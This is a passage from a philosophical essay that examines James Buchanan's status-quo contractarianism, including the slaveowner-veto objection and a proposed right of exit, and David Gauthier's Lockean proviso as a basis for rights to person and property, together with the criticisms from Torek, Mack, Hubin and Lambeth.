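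The demand is fair, but Buchanan needs a baseline too. When he says that a reform harms A, he is comparing the result with what A has now. If he compared it with what A would have without predation, the same reform might count as ending a benefit A should never have had. Samuels similarly wrote that Buchanan's test was only one of many possible standards for judging government. Buchanan's uncertainty about values may be a reason for caution about imposing reforms, but it doesn't show that present holdings are the right baseline.

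### The price of agreement

A unanimity rule would block almost every reform if the losers could not be paid. According to Meadowcroft, Buchanan and Tullock wrote in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that the test of unanimity is identical to the test of compensation. A reform passes if the winners can pay the losers enough to get their agreement and still be better off.

For Buchanan, the winners from a reform must actually compensate the losers. Economists often use a weaker test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, under which a reform is efficient if the winners *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Munger and Vanberg give two reasons why Buchanan rejected this test. He thought that a person's preferences take shape only when he makes a choice, so an expert has nothing to measure beforehand. Even if preferences did exist beforehand, an expert could only guess at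 them. If a reformer claims that £1,000 will compensate A for losing a right of way, he can test the claim by offering A the money.

The compensation can be large. Boettke (2013), in *Peter Boettke's second comment on Brennan et al*, says that reformers must offer people who hold a privilege the present value of the income they expect from it, and must credibly promise to pay. Suppose a licence brings its holder £10,000 a year, and he discounts future income at 5 per cent. If he expects to keep the licence for ever, its present value is £10,000 divided by 0.05, or £200,000. If he thinks there is also a 5 per cent chance each year of losing it after he has collected that year's income, the value falls to £100,000. The payment needed to win his consent therefore depends on how likely he thinks he is to keep the licence.

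In Boettke's reading, Buchanan gives the status quo no moral weight, and compensation is needed because privileged groups will otherwise block reform. This explains why a reformer should pay someone who can obstruct him, but not why he should pay someone whom a majority can outvote. If Buchanan wants that person compensated too, he needs the moral claim that nobody should lose an existing right without agreeing to it, which gives the status quo moral weight.

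Buchanan did allow some objections to be ignored. In a 1959 paper that Meadowcroft discusses, he wrote that the absolute unanimity rule must be broken when "anti-social" or unreasonable people obstruct an improvement. Meadowcroft takes him to mean people who oppose a change that would leave them no worse off. On that reading, a neighbour who would lose nothing from the irrigation channel but vetoes it out of spite can be overruled. The exception does not cover someone whose own rights would shrink, however bad those rights may be.

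### When the balance of strength changes

Existing holders sometimes agree to give something up. Buchanan explains why with his earlier example of A and B, who hold 15 and 7 units under a settlement made when anarchy would have given them 10 and 2. Once A thinks that anarchy would now leave them with 6 each, A sees that B has less reason than before to respect the settlement. Buchanan suggests that A may then accept a new division of 13 and 9.

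A fresh bargain from 6 and 6 would give A and B 11 units each, so 13 and 9 is halfway between the existing rights and that outcome. Buchanan doesn't explain the figure, but A could reach it by weighing the risk of collapse. If A thinks there is an even chance that the present order will collapse and that a new contract will then give him 11 units, his expected holding is (15 + 11)/2 = 13. B's is (7 + 11)/2 = 9. By agreeing to those terms now, both also avoid the losses they would suffer in a collapse. If A put the chance of collapse at only one in five, his expected holding would be 14.2, and leaving those losses aside, he would give up at most 0.8 of a unit.

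A will give up more if he doubts that a new contract would follow a collapse. If he expects to be stuck in anarchy with 6 units, he should accept 13 once the chance of collapse exceeds two in nine, or about 22 per cent. The natural distribution can therefore influence existing rights long before anyone fights, although both parties may misjudge that distribution.

With two people, the pressure on A to renegotiate comes from B, who can bring the whole system down by himself. In a larger community, the pressure comes through the state, which enforces the contract. Buchanan shows this by adding a third person, C. Under anarchy, A, B and C would have had 10, 2 and 2, and the contract gave them 15, 7 and 7. Even if A thinks that anarchy would now leave them with 6 each, he has no reason to make concessions while he trusts the state to protect his 15. He becomes willing to bargain when he suspects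 that the state is growing reluctant to punish violations on his behalf.

Buchanan generalises this with the idea of renegotiation expectations, the range of terms that people think they could get if the social contract were bargained afresh. A person whose present rights fall within that range is more likely to obey the law voluntarily, even if he never agreed to it. B's 7 units were within the range when anarchy would have given him 2, but they are well outside it when he could expect about 11. Buchanan imagines a first generation in which 0.001 per cent of all behaviour violates people's rights. Their sons feel less bound by the contract, and some could expect better terms. With the same policing, violations rise tenfold, to 0.01 per cent. The community can then spend more on enforcement or renegotiate. Buchanan thinks more enforcement will often be politically difficult, which leaves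 renegotiation.

He also predicts who will favour it. A surgeon would keep the abilities that earn her income if the social order collapsed, at least if they come from general intelligence or physical skill, whereas an heir's income depends on a title deed. The heir could expect much less from a new contract, so he has more to gain by giving up part of his wealth in return for security in the rest. Buchanan suggests that this partly explains why children of wealthy families often speak of justice. The prediction is only approximate because, as he notes, a concertmaster's skill might be worthless in anarchy even though it too belongs to her person.

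*Beyond Pragmatism* illustrates this kind of bargain with dollar figures. A rich man owns an asset that yields $100,000 a year, half of which goes in tax. A poor man earns $5,000. The government spends the $50,000 on projects worth only $10,000 to the rich man and $20,000 to the poor man, so their real incomes are $60,000 and $25,000. The rich man offers a third of his asset if the poor man agrees to abolish the tax and the projects. The rich man ends up with $66,667 and the poor man with $38,333.

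The gain comes from ending a wasteful programme, for which the government collected $50,000 and delivered benefits worth $30,000. On Buchanan's terms, the poor man gets two thirds of the $20,000 saved. Any transfer of between a fifth and two fifths of the asset would leave both men better off. Starting from the status quo therefore need not preserve the existing distribution of wealth. But the outcome depends heavily on the poor man's vote. If he had no vote and no share in the public projects, he would start with $5,000, and the rich man could buy his consent for almost nothing.

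Buchanan treats past wrongs in the same forward-looking way. Governments and individuals may have broken the original contract many times, if there ever was one, but he says that people must still evaluate the status quo "as if it were legitimate contractually". That evaluation can find that existing rights are not legitimate, if they lie far outside what most people could expect from renegotiation. A history of unpunished violations makes such a gap between rights and expectations more likely and makes the law harder to enforce, but it counts only through these present effects. Buchanan's test would therefore give the same result for two communities with the same holdings, strengths and expectations, even if the rich acquired their land by purchase in one and by massacre in the other.

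Buchanan admits that the process may fail. People whom the status quo favours may refuse to make concessions, especially if they control the government that enforces their rights. They may think their position is invulnerable, and for a time they may be right, since he says a sufficiently determined government can maintain almost any set of rights. In that case, the state has become the agent of a favoured coalition. He thinks such an order risks revolution or a collapse into anarchy. Although this is a warning to the coalition, it gives the people whom the order disadvantages no legitimate way to change their position while the people who enforce it remain loyal.

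### Whether slaveowners could veto abolition

Slavery is the clearest case of such a coalition. Meadowcroft found only one direct reference to American slavery in all Buchanan's published work, a remark that its immorality provided the impetus for the Civil War. Buchanan never worked out what his principle meant for abolition, but Meadowcroft does so by combining two parts of the theory. Buchanan interprets slavery as an agreement that gave masters and slaves their respective rights, and he says that a change in rights needs the consent of everyone who holds them. Abolition therefore needs the consent of slaveowners, who don't count as unreasonable obstructors because they would lose rights.

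The figures from the earlier slave contract show how much the enslaved person might have to give up for that consent. He produced 8 units, handed over 6 and kept 2. If he would also produce 8 as a free man, the owner will not release him for less than 6, so he would keep at most the 2 he has now. He might still agree, since he values freedom apart from goods, but the price would have to come out of his subsistence. If he would produce 11 units when free, he could hand over 7 and keep 4. Both would then have more than under slavery, though the former slave would give up most of what he produced.

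When freedom doesn't raise output, abolition merely transfers goods from the owner to the person he enslaved. Economists call it rent seeking when people spend resources to obtain a transfer through law or politics. Samuels (2004), in *The Status of the Status Quo*, recalls Buchanan insisting at a conference that rent seeking was objectionable when it moved wealth without making anything more productive. Samuels answered that this use of the term protects existing law and its beneficiaries. A campaign against slavery illustrates Samuels's objection, because if only goods count, the campaigners in this example would be wasting resources on a transfer. The result changes only if the enslaved person's own valuation of his freedom is counted, and even then the owner can still veto abolition.

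With the Slavery Abolition Act 1833, the British Parliament ended slavery in the colonies the Act covered without requiring each owner to consent or the enslaved to buy their freedom. Taxpayers provided £20 million for the slaveowners, and the enslaved received no money. When the Act took effect in August 1834, it freed children under six at once, but made older people "apprentices" who still had to work for their former owners without wages for much of the week. The owners therefore received labour from the people they had enslaved as well as money from taxpayers. Apprenticeship was due to end in 1838 for domestic and other non-field workers and in 1840 for field workers, but it ended for both groups in 1838.

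Meadowcroft considers two defences of Britain's payment to slave owners. The economic historian Douglass North suggested that it may have spared Britain a conflict like the American Civil War. Others have pointed out that the taxpayers who funded it had themselves benefited from slavery by buying cheap goods that slaves produced. But the payment treated ownership of human beings as a right worth compensating, and it remains a source of inherited wealth in Britain. Meadowcroft allows that such a payment might still be the least bad policy if it frees people without a war.

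But the British case is poor evidence for unanimity. Parliament set the total compensation, and no individual owner could stop the Act by refusing his share. The taxpayers did not all consent, and nobody sought the consent of the enslaved. At most, the case suggests that money can reduce resistance to a reform that a legislature is prepared to impose. Buchanan's account of basic rights may not support the owners' claim to compensation either. If the constitution of the empire allowed Parliament to abolish slavery, the owners held their slaves subject to Parliament's decision, like the man with his ten units. Whether Parliament had to pay them would depend on that constitution, not on the mere existence of slavery.

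In a 1988 essay that Meadowcroft quotes, Buchanan says that accepting the status quo as a starting point implies "neither approbation nor condemnation". He meant only that there is nowhere else to begin. This is a good answer to the charge that he approved of slavery, but it doesn't answer Meadowcroft's objection, which concerns the owners' veto. A person can condemn slavery and still hold that it may end only when the owners agree. The enslaved would then remain enslaved for as long as the owners refused.

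Samuels raised the general form of this objection in Buchanan and Samuels (1975), *On Some Fundamental Issues in Political Economy*, a published exchange of letters. Petach quotes him as writing that unanimity gives a veto to the already privileged and cements "their mortgage upon the future". Petach notes that the libertarian Murray Rothbard, at the other end of the political spectrum, made a similar objection, calling the unanimity rule a fallacious support for whatever status quo exists.

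Munger and Vanberg mention a less absolute reading of Buchanan's work that could answer the objection from slavery. On this reading, unanimous agreement is sufficient to make a change legitimate but isn't necessary. It holds that economists study exchange, so they look for reforms that everyone can accept and take no position on the rest. Abolition without the owners' consent could then be legitimate. But Buchanan's theory would no longer rule out imposed reforms in general, which he plainly wanted it to do when he asked who was entitled to impose them.

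Another possibility is to ask what people *would* agree to. Holcombe (2020), in *James M. Buchanan's constitutional project*, describes hypothetical agreement as Buchanan's benchmark for constitutional rules, and Boettke recalls the economist Leland Yeager's joke that "conceptual unanimity" means "NOT unanimity". If hypothetical agreement is enough, a real slaveowner's refusal may not be decisive. But the result depends on where the hypothetical bargain begins. An owner who knows that he is an owner would still refuse uncompensated abolition. If nobody knew whether he would be an owner or a slave, everyone would have a strong reason to reject slavery, but this assumption is close to Rawls's veil of ignorance. *Beyond Pragmatism* instead expressly looks for agreement among people who are unequal when they bargain.

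Holcombe and the political theorist Norman Barry, whom Meadowcroft also discusses, think the problem comes from a conflict between Buchanan's classical liberalism, which puts individual liberty first, and his contractarianism, which accepts whatever people agree to from their existing positions. Meadowcroft instead sees a conflict between Buchanan's belief that people are ends in themselves and his belief that no value stands above their agreements. If no outside value limits what people may agree to, they can agree to an arrangement that treats one person as a mere means to another's ends.

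### What a right to leave would change

Meadowcroft proposes adding a right of exit to Buchanan's theory, an idea he takes from Chandran Kukathas and Robert Nozick. Kukathas pictures a liberal society as a sea with many islands, some of them illiberal, whose inhabitants may always leave. Nozick imagines people choosing among communities and never having to stay in one against their will. Such a right would distinguish consensual bargains from those maintained by force, because one could ask whether people would stay if they were able to leave. Gauthier had already observed that slaves would not. With a right of exit, an enslaved person could end the arrangement by leaving, and the owner could neither veto this nor demand payment for agreeing to it.

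The right is deliberately narrow. Meadowcroft says it would not allow governments to rearrange other rights whenever they disapproved of a bargain. A low-paid worker who could leave his job but stays has no claim to a higher wage under this right.

Buchanan valued exit, and he favoured federal systems partly because people can move between their units. But he refused to assume a right to exit before any agreement. He also doubted that the lack of an exit makes slavery unique, since a citizen outvoted in a democracy can't easily escape its taxes either. In his 1988 reply to Gauthier, he argued that we can call slavery coercive only by comparing it with an independent life that the slave could actually lead. If a stronger person stands ready to capture the slave again, no such life is available. By this reasoning, we can't call the master's treatment of the slave coercive, because the master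 has the power to prevent an independent life. This conclusion follows only if we must compare slavery with what is feasible while the master remains free to use force, which is the natural distribution.

Meadowcroft tries to derive the exit right from ideas Buchanan already held. Buchanan thought that human beings, unlike dogs, can imagine becoming different and choose to change themselves. He also thought people create and recognise rights in ordinary encounters, as when they respect a queue. He wrote that a thief who takes a wallet in Central Park coerces his victim, because everyone, including the thief, accepts that the wallet was the victim's. Meadowcroft concludes that putting someone in chains violates that person too, whatever the formal law is.

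The comparison with the wallet is weaker than it looks. In Buchanan's account, the theft is coercive because the people involved agree about who owns the wallet. In a slave society, the owners, the courts and many bystanders agree that the slave belongs to his master. If rights come from shared recognition, the master's claim would count as a right. The capacity to imagine a better life explains why an enslaved person wants to leave, but it doesn't show that others must let him.

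A better argument starts from the equal standing of each person, which is what makes unanimity attractive. Buchanan wrote that "Each man counts for one, and that is that." If everyone's consent matters equally, the enslaved person's refusal to continue the arrangement should count as much as the owner's refusal to change it. But Buchanan's rule lets either of them veto a change and neither of them veto the arrangement's continuation. Vanberg (2026) describes Buchanan's programme as a search for the source of legitimacy in arrangements "among free and equal persons". A slave and his master are not free and equal under the law that binds them, so their positions under that law are an odd place to start looking for legitimate agreement.

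Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of unanimity. Under collective unanimity, which it attributes to Buchanan and Tullock, an action is legitimate only if the whole political body authorises it. Under individual unanimity, any group of people who agree on something may go ahead. If ten enslaved people agree to leave and farm together, they need their owner's approval under the collective version but not under the individual one. An exit right moves Buchanan's theory from collective towards individual unanimity.

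The exit right also moves the baseline. In anarchy, the weak person kept 1 unit after raids, and under slavery he keeps 2. If he may leave but the strong person may still raid him, leaving takes him back to 1 unit, so the right is worth nothing to him. It has value only if the strong person may not prey on him after he leaves. With that protection he could produce 8 units for himself, and this becomes his fallback in any new bargain. For his own labour, the exit right has therefore replaced the natural distribution with the direct-production position, which is what he would have if nobody preyed on him.

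Meadowcroft therefore brings in part of a non-coercive baseline. The exit right covers a person's body and movements but leaves open what he may take with him. If A may leave the community with all 15 of his units, he can block any reform that would make him worse off by threatening to go, so exit strengthens those who already hold wealth. If he must leave some of his units behind, someone has to decide how many are properly his. The same difficulty arises for a freed worker when the former owners hold all the land. He may leave the estate, find nowhere to grow food, and return to work for the same man at whatever wage he offers. The exit right protects his decision to leave but gives him no claim to land, even if the owner first got it by driving the worker's family off.

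## How Gauthier's proviso removes coercion and whether it yields ownership

In the seventh chapter of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier uses one rule to settle claims to land and to a person's own body. The rule excludes gains made by taking advantage of others from the initial bargaining position, and Gauthier derives rights to person and property from it. People have these rights before they bargain, whereas in Buchanan's theory they have none until they have bargained.

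Gauthier's case for the proviso begins with people's willingness to keep agreements. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes him as saying that if you seize what I have made and then offer me a deal, I may have to accept it but will not comply voluntarily. Even if he is right, we still need to ask what the proviso forbids and whether ownership follows from it.

### What the proviso forbids

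Gauthier's proviso, named after a condition in Locke's theory of property, forbids a person to worsen the situation of others unless he must do so to avoid worsening his own. Lehning quotes a shorter version, which "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another".

Gauthier measures bettering and worsening against what people could expect in each other's absence. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, spell out the two comparisons. Taken together, they mean that A violates the proviso if his action has both of these results:

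A's outcome > what A would have had without B

B's outcome < what B would have had without A

The table applies this absence test to three cases, with invented figures.

| Case | Person acting: with the other / without | Other person: with the one acting / without | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, who grows 8 units, takes 6 of the 10 that B has grown | 14 / 8 | 4 / 10 | Forbidden |
| An upstream fisherman dumps waste that kills fish downstream | 10 / 10 | 4 / 9 | Allowed |
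| A passer-by lets a stranger drown | No difference | Drowns either way | Allowed |

A gains from the theft only because B is there to grow the crop, and B would keep all 10 units if A were not there.

In Gauthier's own example, a fisherman dumps waste that leaves his downstream neighbour with five fewer fish. He would dump the same waste and catch the same 10 fish if nobody lived downstream, so he gains nothing from his neighbour's presence and the proviso allows the pollution. If carting the waste away would take him half a day's work, both versions of the rule let him dump it, because carting it away would leave him worse off than if he were alone. If he could cart it away at no loss to himself, the longer version forbids the dumping and the shorter one allows it. Hubin and Lambeth treat the shorter version as the clearer statement of Gauthier's view.

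Gauthier distinguishes worsening a person's situation from failing to better it, and his proviso covers only worsening. A passer-by who leaves a stranger to drown doesn't worsen her situation, because she would also drown if he were absent. A boatman could demand everything she owns for pulling her out without violating the proviso, since she would still be better off than if he were absent. Any limit on his price must come from Gauthier's rule for dividing the gains from cooperation.

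The passer-by violates the proviso if he pushes her in to steal her purse, but not if he gets neither profit nor pleasure from pushing her in. Torek (1994) notes in *Liberties, Not Rights* that the rule permits great harm as long as the person inflicting it is no better off than he would have been in the victim's absence. This makes the proviso a poor guide to decent conduct, but Gauthier uses it for the narrower purpose of identifying gains that nobody may bring to the bargaining table. Someone who harms others for no benefit has no such gains.

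### How it differs from Locke's and Nozick's versions

Locke held that a person may take something from the commons by mixing his labour with it, provided that he leaves "enough, and as good" for others and doesn't waste what he takes. Read literally, this rules out taking anything scarce. If ten families each want a field on an island that has only nine, no family can fence one off and leave one as good for each of the others.

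In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick replaced the literal condition with what he took to be its purpose. In his version, taking an unowned thing gives no permanent property right if people who can no longer use it end up worse off. A family could fence the last field if those without land did at least as well as before, for example by working for wages.

Gauthier adds an exception to Nozick's proviso for people avoiding a loss of their own, because in some situations somebody has to lose. He also applies the proviso to all interaction among people who hope to cooperate, whereas Locke and Nozick apply theirs to the acquisition of things. Nozick relies on a separate ban on aggression to cover other interactions. Nozick says polluters must compensate the people they harm, and Torek observes that he doesn't make this depend on whether the polluter gains from his victims' presence.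 Nozick's polluter would therefore owe compensation in a case where Gauthier's fisherman owes none.

Gauthier's exception goes further than it needs to. Hubin and Lambeth object that it would let someone impose an enormous loss on others to avoid a trivial one himself. According to Torek, Gauthier does require such a person to keep the loss to others as small as possible. But he need only choose the least harmful of the actions that protect him. A farmer may flood his neighbour's barn if that is the only way to save a fence post. Hubin and Lambeth would also require the loss imposed to be proportionate to the loss avoided, which Gauthier could accept without giving up the absence test.

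### The right to one's own powers

Gauthier first uses the proviso to derive each person's exclusive right to his own body and abilities, a right Locke had defended on theological grounds. If everyone else disappeared, A could still use his own hands but not B's. So using his own hands does not in itself make A better off than he would be alone. Forcing B to work does make A better off, and it leaves B worse off than he would be in A's absence, because B can't use his powers for himself.

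By this argument, the slave contract is wrong because the strong person receives 6 units that he could not have without the weak person, who keeps 2 but would have 8 if the strong person were not there. The strong person therefore can't count the weak person's output as part of his starting position.

Hubin and Lambeth find a gap in this argument by adding a second, crueller slaveowner. Suppose he would take over the same slaves if the first owner were absent, and would leave each of them only one unit. The slaves are then one unit better off with the first owner than they would be without him, so the first owner doesn't worsen their situation. To close the gap, Gauthier would have to imagine the second owner absent too, but that changes the comparison from one person's absence to a world without slaveowners.

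Hubin and Lambeth's next case is a doctor who puts people into a trance every night and makes them work for him. They wake up rested and never find out. Gauthier measures a person's situation by how well it satisfies his preferences, so he can say that the victims are worse off if they would object to this use of their bodies. But this measure fails when somebody has manipulated the preferences themselves. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a father who stunts his children's development until they want nothing except to serve him. Their preferences are better satisfied with him than without him, so by this measure he does not violate the proviso.

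Under the same measure, the proviso can also forbid too much. Hubin and Lambeth describe two rival farmers, one skilled and one not. Suppose the skilled farmer would have 10 units of satisfaction alone in the valley, but has 12 because he enjoys outdoing his neighbour. The neighbour would have 6 alone, but has 4 because he hates losing. The skilled farmer then violates the proviso merely by farming well, and must compensate his neighbour before he may use his full abilities.

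Gauthier avoids this result by assuming that the parties take no interest in how the others fare. Jan Narveson thinks that most people don't care much about their relative position, but Hubin and Lambeth disagree. They add that even someone who wants only more goods should care about his position relative to others, because it affects what he can get from them. The equal-split formula supports them, since A gains half a unit in the settlement for every unit B loses at the baseline. But that interest comes from the bargain, and Gauthier needs to measure the parties' positions before bargaining begins, so he can reasonably leave it out of the baseline, along with envy. He has a weaker answer to the case of the manipulative father, whose children want nothing for themselves because of what he did to them.

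### The fruits of labour and two kinds of payment

Gauthier next considers what people make with their powers. Suppose A cultivates a plot and intends to eat the crop. He would do the same if he were alone, so he doesn't gain through interaction, even if he has taken a plot that B would otherwise have farmed. If B seizes the crop, B violates the proviso, because he gains from A's work and leaves A worse off than A would have been without B.

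B can avoid the violation by compensating A. Gauthier concludes that A has a right *in* the effects of his labour but not yet an exclusive right *to* them. He explains the difference using Nozick's distinction between full compensation, which leaves A with no net loss, and market compensation, which is the price A could get if he were free to refuse.

Suppose a sack of grain is worth 4 units to A, counting his labour and the use he had planned for it, and 9 units to B. If B may take the sack as long as A is fully compensated, B pays 4 and keeps the whole gain of 5. If A could refuse to sell, any price between 4 and 9 would benefit both, and an equal split of the gain would give A 6.5, so the right to refuse would be worth 2.5 units to him.

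The difference is smaller if A has other buyers. Suppose a third person, C, would have paid 7. Torek counts such trades as part of the producer's intended use, so B would have to pay 7 as full compensation. If A and B split the remaining gain equally, the price would be 8. Exclusive ownership now gives A only one more unit, which A gets because B wants the grain more than anyone else. The philosopher Eric Mack (1992), in *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent*, points out that the difference almost disappears under perfect competition.

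To compare the two kinds of payment, Mack uses a distinction that the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed drew in 1972. A property rule forbids taking a thing without its holder's agreement, while a liability rule lets anyone take it by paying a value that someone other than the holder determines. Mack argues that if only a liability rule protects a producer, a person who deliberately takes the crop and pays for it has committed no crime. Before a social contract, there is also no court to decide what the crop was worth, and a taker who sets the price himself can easily underestimate the producer's loss.

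### Costs imposed on trading partners

As Torek reads the text, once the polluter intends to trade, Gauthier requires him to give full compensation for all the costs his activities impose on others. The pollution has cut the downstream fisherman's catch from 9 to 4, so he has to buy fish and will pay more for them. If the price rises from one basket of berries to two, the polluter profits from the shortage he caused. He then betters himself through interaction that worsens his neighbour's situation, which the proviso forbids.

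Compensation removes this advantage before the two negotiate. The polluter has to make up for the five lost fish, so the pollution doesn't leave his neighbour hungry when they start to trade. But he owes no compensation if he wants nothing from anyone downstream.

Mack doubts that Gauthier can confine this reasoning to pollution. A strong and energetic Robinson Crusoe will also get better terms from a weak one, so his right to use his own strength might depend on how it affects trade. When only two people are involved, Gauthier can answer with the absence test. The weak Crusoe can refuse to trade, so the other's strength leaves him no worse off than he would be alone, whereas the other's pollution makes him worse off.

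But the problem returns when third parties, such as customers, are involved. Suppose a skilled baker attracts all of an unskilled baker's customers, then hires him at a low wage. The unskilled baker would have had those customers in the skilled baker's absence. Like the polluter, the skilled baker gains from an exchange after weakening his trading partner. If all such costs require compensation, the skilled baker owes money for being good at baking. Gauthier needs to distinguish costs that come from using one's own powers from costs that come from damaging what others use, and the absence test doesn't do this.

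### Eve encloses part of the island

Gauthier still has to show how people can own land and goods exclusively. He imagines several families who use an island in common. Eve, the head of one family, wants part of it for her family alone. Her claim holds only if she can seek exclusive use without violating the proviso and anyone who interferes with her claim would violate it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five families get 50 units from the island in common use, or 10 each. Eve encloses a tenth of the land. Because she can now rely on keeping what she grows, she cultivates it intensively and gets 14 units. The remaining land yields 45 units in common use, so the other four families get 11.25 each, and everyone is better off.

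The figures also limit how much she may take. If she encloses a fraction *s* of the island, each of the other families gets 50(1 − *s*)/4, which is at least 10 as long as *s* is no more than a fifth. If she enclosed 30 per cent, each would get only 8.75, and she would fail the first test unless they gained enough by trading with her to make up the difference.

Gauthier thinks Eve also passes the second test. Someone who restores common use destroys the benefits of secure cultivation and gains only at the expense of most of the islanders. Someone who takes over Eve's plot for himself takes advantage of her even more plainly. Gauthier concludes that Eve has an exclusive right to the land, and others must pay a price she accepts for anything she grows there.

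Gauthier compares the enclosure with common use, not with Eve's absence, and this affects the result. If Eve were not on the island, the other four families would share 50 units and have 12.5 each, which is more than the 11.25 they get after the enclosure. He starts from common use because Eve was already entitled to use the land along with everyone else and gives up that right in the remaining commons. But he has moved from comparing a person's presence with their absence to comparing two systems of land use.

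Mack draws an odd consequence from the second comparison. Suppose every family owns a plot and all but one freely return theirs to common use. The last owner loses the benefits of living among productive private owners, so the others seem to have worsened her situation. If the proviso forbids this, people may acquire private property but may not jointly give it up.

### Torek's objections

Torek accepts the proviso for the sake of argument but denies that ownership follows from it. He begins with the fruits of labour. Suppose a grower occupies the only fertile field, so his neighbour has to use poor land. She harvests 8 units but would have harvested 12 from the fertile field if he were not there. Taking 4 units of his crop would leave her no better off than she would be in his absence, so she would not violate the proviso or owe him anything. If he farmed badly and grew only 3 units, she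 could take them all.

Torek adds a version in which the neighbour is allergic to the grower's corn. She burns it to enrich her own soil with its minerals, then grows wheat. She has ruined his harvest, but if he had never come, she would have had the richer soil without this trouble. The crop depends on soil and sunlight as well as labour, and the grower's absence would have left the soil and sunlight for her.

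The objection changes the non-coercive baseline in the running example. A and B produce 8 and 10 units when they live side by side without stealing. Suppose that A would produce 9 units if he had the land to himself, and B would produce 12 if he did. Each may then take goods from the other until he has that amount. They cannot both reach these limits, which total 21 units, because they produce only 18. If we ignore losses from raiding, the proviso allows any baseline from 6 units for A and 12 for B to 9 units each.

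When the total available through cooperation is 22, bargaining from these baselines gives A between 8 and 11, and B the rest. Bargaining from the natural distribution would give A 15. Torek's objection therefore leaves the baseline uncertain by a few units, but it doesn't restore most of what A gained by predation.

Gauthier's rule about trading partners could reduce this uncertainty. A's presence leaves B 2 units worse off, and B's presence leaves A 1 unit worse off. If each compensated the other, they would start from 7 and 11. Torek sets the rule aside because he assumes the person who takes the crop is not trading with the grower. But people about to make a social contract do expect to trade, so Gauthier could require them to compensate each other for these losses. Labour would then give the producer a claim to what his work adds, once he has compensated others for the resources he has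 kept from them.

Torek's second objection concerns goods that nobody has produced. In the simple world Gauthier uses to criticise Buchanan, fixed amounts of a scarce good fall from the sky onto two people. Gauthier thinks each should keep what falls on her. But if one of them were alone, the other's portion would land on the ground and she would find it, so taking it gets her no more than she would have had in the other's absence. If 10 units fall on one person and 2 on the other, either could take all 12 without violating the proviso. Neither therefore has a claim to goods just because they fall on her.

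Torek says that people are at liberty to compete for goods that nobody made. They might settle into a pattern in which each works hard to defend what she is using and makes little effort to seize what the other uses. He says this result would come from prudence, not morality. It closely resembles Buchanan's natural distribution. The proviso can rule out gains from another person's labour, but it offers no alternative to Buchanan's starting point when people fight over things that nobody made.

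Torek's most serious objection is to Eve's exclusive right. He asks what "exclusive use" means before anyone has established that the right exists. If it means that others have a duty to keep off her land, Gauthier is assuming the duty his argument is supposed to prove. Torek adds that only actions can violate the proviso, and a duty is not an action.

It could instead mean that the other families in fact keep off. Eve enjoys the benefits of security because they have chosen to leave her alone. Torek imagines a man called Proudhon who ends this arrangement by taking some of Eve's produce, but compensates her fully for her labour and intended use, so she is no worse off. Other families may lose the benefits of trading with her, but Proudhon does not gain from their presence, so he takes no advantage of them.

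Gauthier might answer that Proudhon owes Eve the market price because she now has exclusive use in practice. Torek replies that the relevant baseline is how she would fare without Proudhon. She couldn't charge him anything if he were absent, so she has no claim to the extra amount she could get from him by refusing to sell, and full compensation is enough. Mack had already compared a person who undoes Eve's enclosure with Gauthier's Columbus, who joins the inhabitants of a land in using it and puts pressure on its resources. Columbus is self-sufficient and gains nothing from their presence, so he does not violate the proviso either.

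Gauthier could avoid the circularity by comparing common use with a rule that lets Eve exclude others. Everyone may be better off under the rule, and the comparison does not assume that it is already binding. But this only shows that the families would have a reason to agree to the rule. Eve's right would then come from an agreement, although Gauthier wants her to have it before the bargaining starts. Lehning suggests that the theory would be stronger with two agreements, one to define people's initial rights and another to divide the gains from cooperation.

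This change would affect Eve's share. The enclosure raises the island's output from 50 to 59 units. If Eve brings her right to the bargain, she starts with 14 and the others with 11.25 each. If the families instead bargain from common use and split the gain equally, each gets 11.8, assuming the figures already allow for Eve's extra work. The enclosure is secure only if the others keep off it, so they have a good case for treating the extra 9 units as a gain from cooperation.

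They might also prefer a different rule. Torek argues against Nozick that a system of property doesn't bind a person merely because he benefits from it, since he may be able to think of another that would benefit everyone and suit him better. The philosopher Samuel Freeman similarly objects to Gauthier that if several systems would improve on common use, the proviso does not determine which one self-interested people should accept.

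In a 1990 paper that Torek discusses, Mack instead defends property by arguing that people have a natural right to others' compliance with a justifiable practice of property. If a community has already established such a practice, he argues, only its rules are binding. On this view, Proudhon must leave Eve's crop alone if her community recognises enclosures. But Mack's argument relies on a natural right that Gauthier's proviso does not supply. Torek also suspects that any test of which practices are justifiable would already include the property claims it was meant to support.

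Gauthier's argument therefore supports a right to one's own powers against ordinary coercion and a claim to compensation for what one's labour adds. But it does not show that Eve has a right to refuse all offers for her land or crops before the others have agreed to such a right.

### People with nothing to offer

The proviso binds only people who expect to gain from cooperating with each other. In a passage that Mack quotes, Gauthier writes that "without the prospect of agreement and society, there would be no morality". He thinks a rational person accepts the proviso's limits on his conduct to make beneficial cooperation possible, and so has no reason to accept them when he expects no such benefit.

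Even among people who cooperate, the proviso gives nobody a claim to others' help. Gauthier imagines sixteen Robinson Crusoes who live on separate islands and have different abilities. Gauthier says the outcome cannot be unjust if each provides for himself from his own island. A clever Crusoe who can send food to a weaker one does not have to send any, because the weaker one would be just as hungry if the clever one didn't exist.

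People outside the proviso's scope also lose its protection against attack. Suppose C grows 3 units of food a year and has no skill that A can use. A can take 2 units from her each year by spending half a unit on the raid, for a net gain of 1.5. If cooperating with her would bring him only 1 unit a year, he has no self-interested reason to accept the proviso towards her. She would gain its protection if she learned a trade that made cooperation worth 2 units a year to him, and lose it if she became too ill to practise that trade.

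Mack sees a problem with where Gauthier draws this boundary. Two people may have nothing to gain from each other except an end to fighting. If peace doesn't count as cooperation, the proviso doesn't forbid them to attack each other. Gauthier says elsewhere that a pact to avoid mutual destruction does count. But then the ban on aggression is something the two agree to, not a condition they must meet before they negotiate. They are in the same position as Buchanan's two islanders, who start from the natural distribution and negotiate disarmament.

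Large differences in power also weaken the proviso. *24. Morals by Agreement* reports that Gauthier ends the chapter by limiting the proviso to relations between equals, because people with much better technology may do better by coercing others than by cooperating with them. Gauthier does not recommend such domination. He thinks cooperation on these terms is usually fragile and relies on ideology, long-standing historical circumstances and one side's superior technology. The blog post adds that a government has a similar advantage over its subjects, so it may be rational for a government to coerce people in ways that would be irrational for a citizen.

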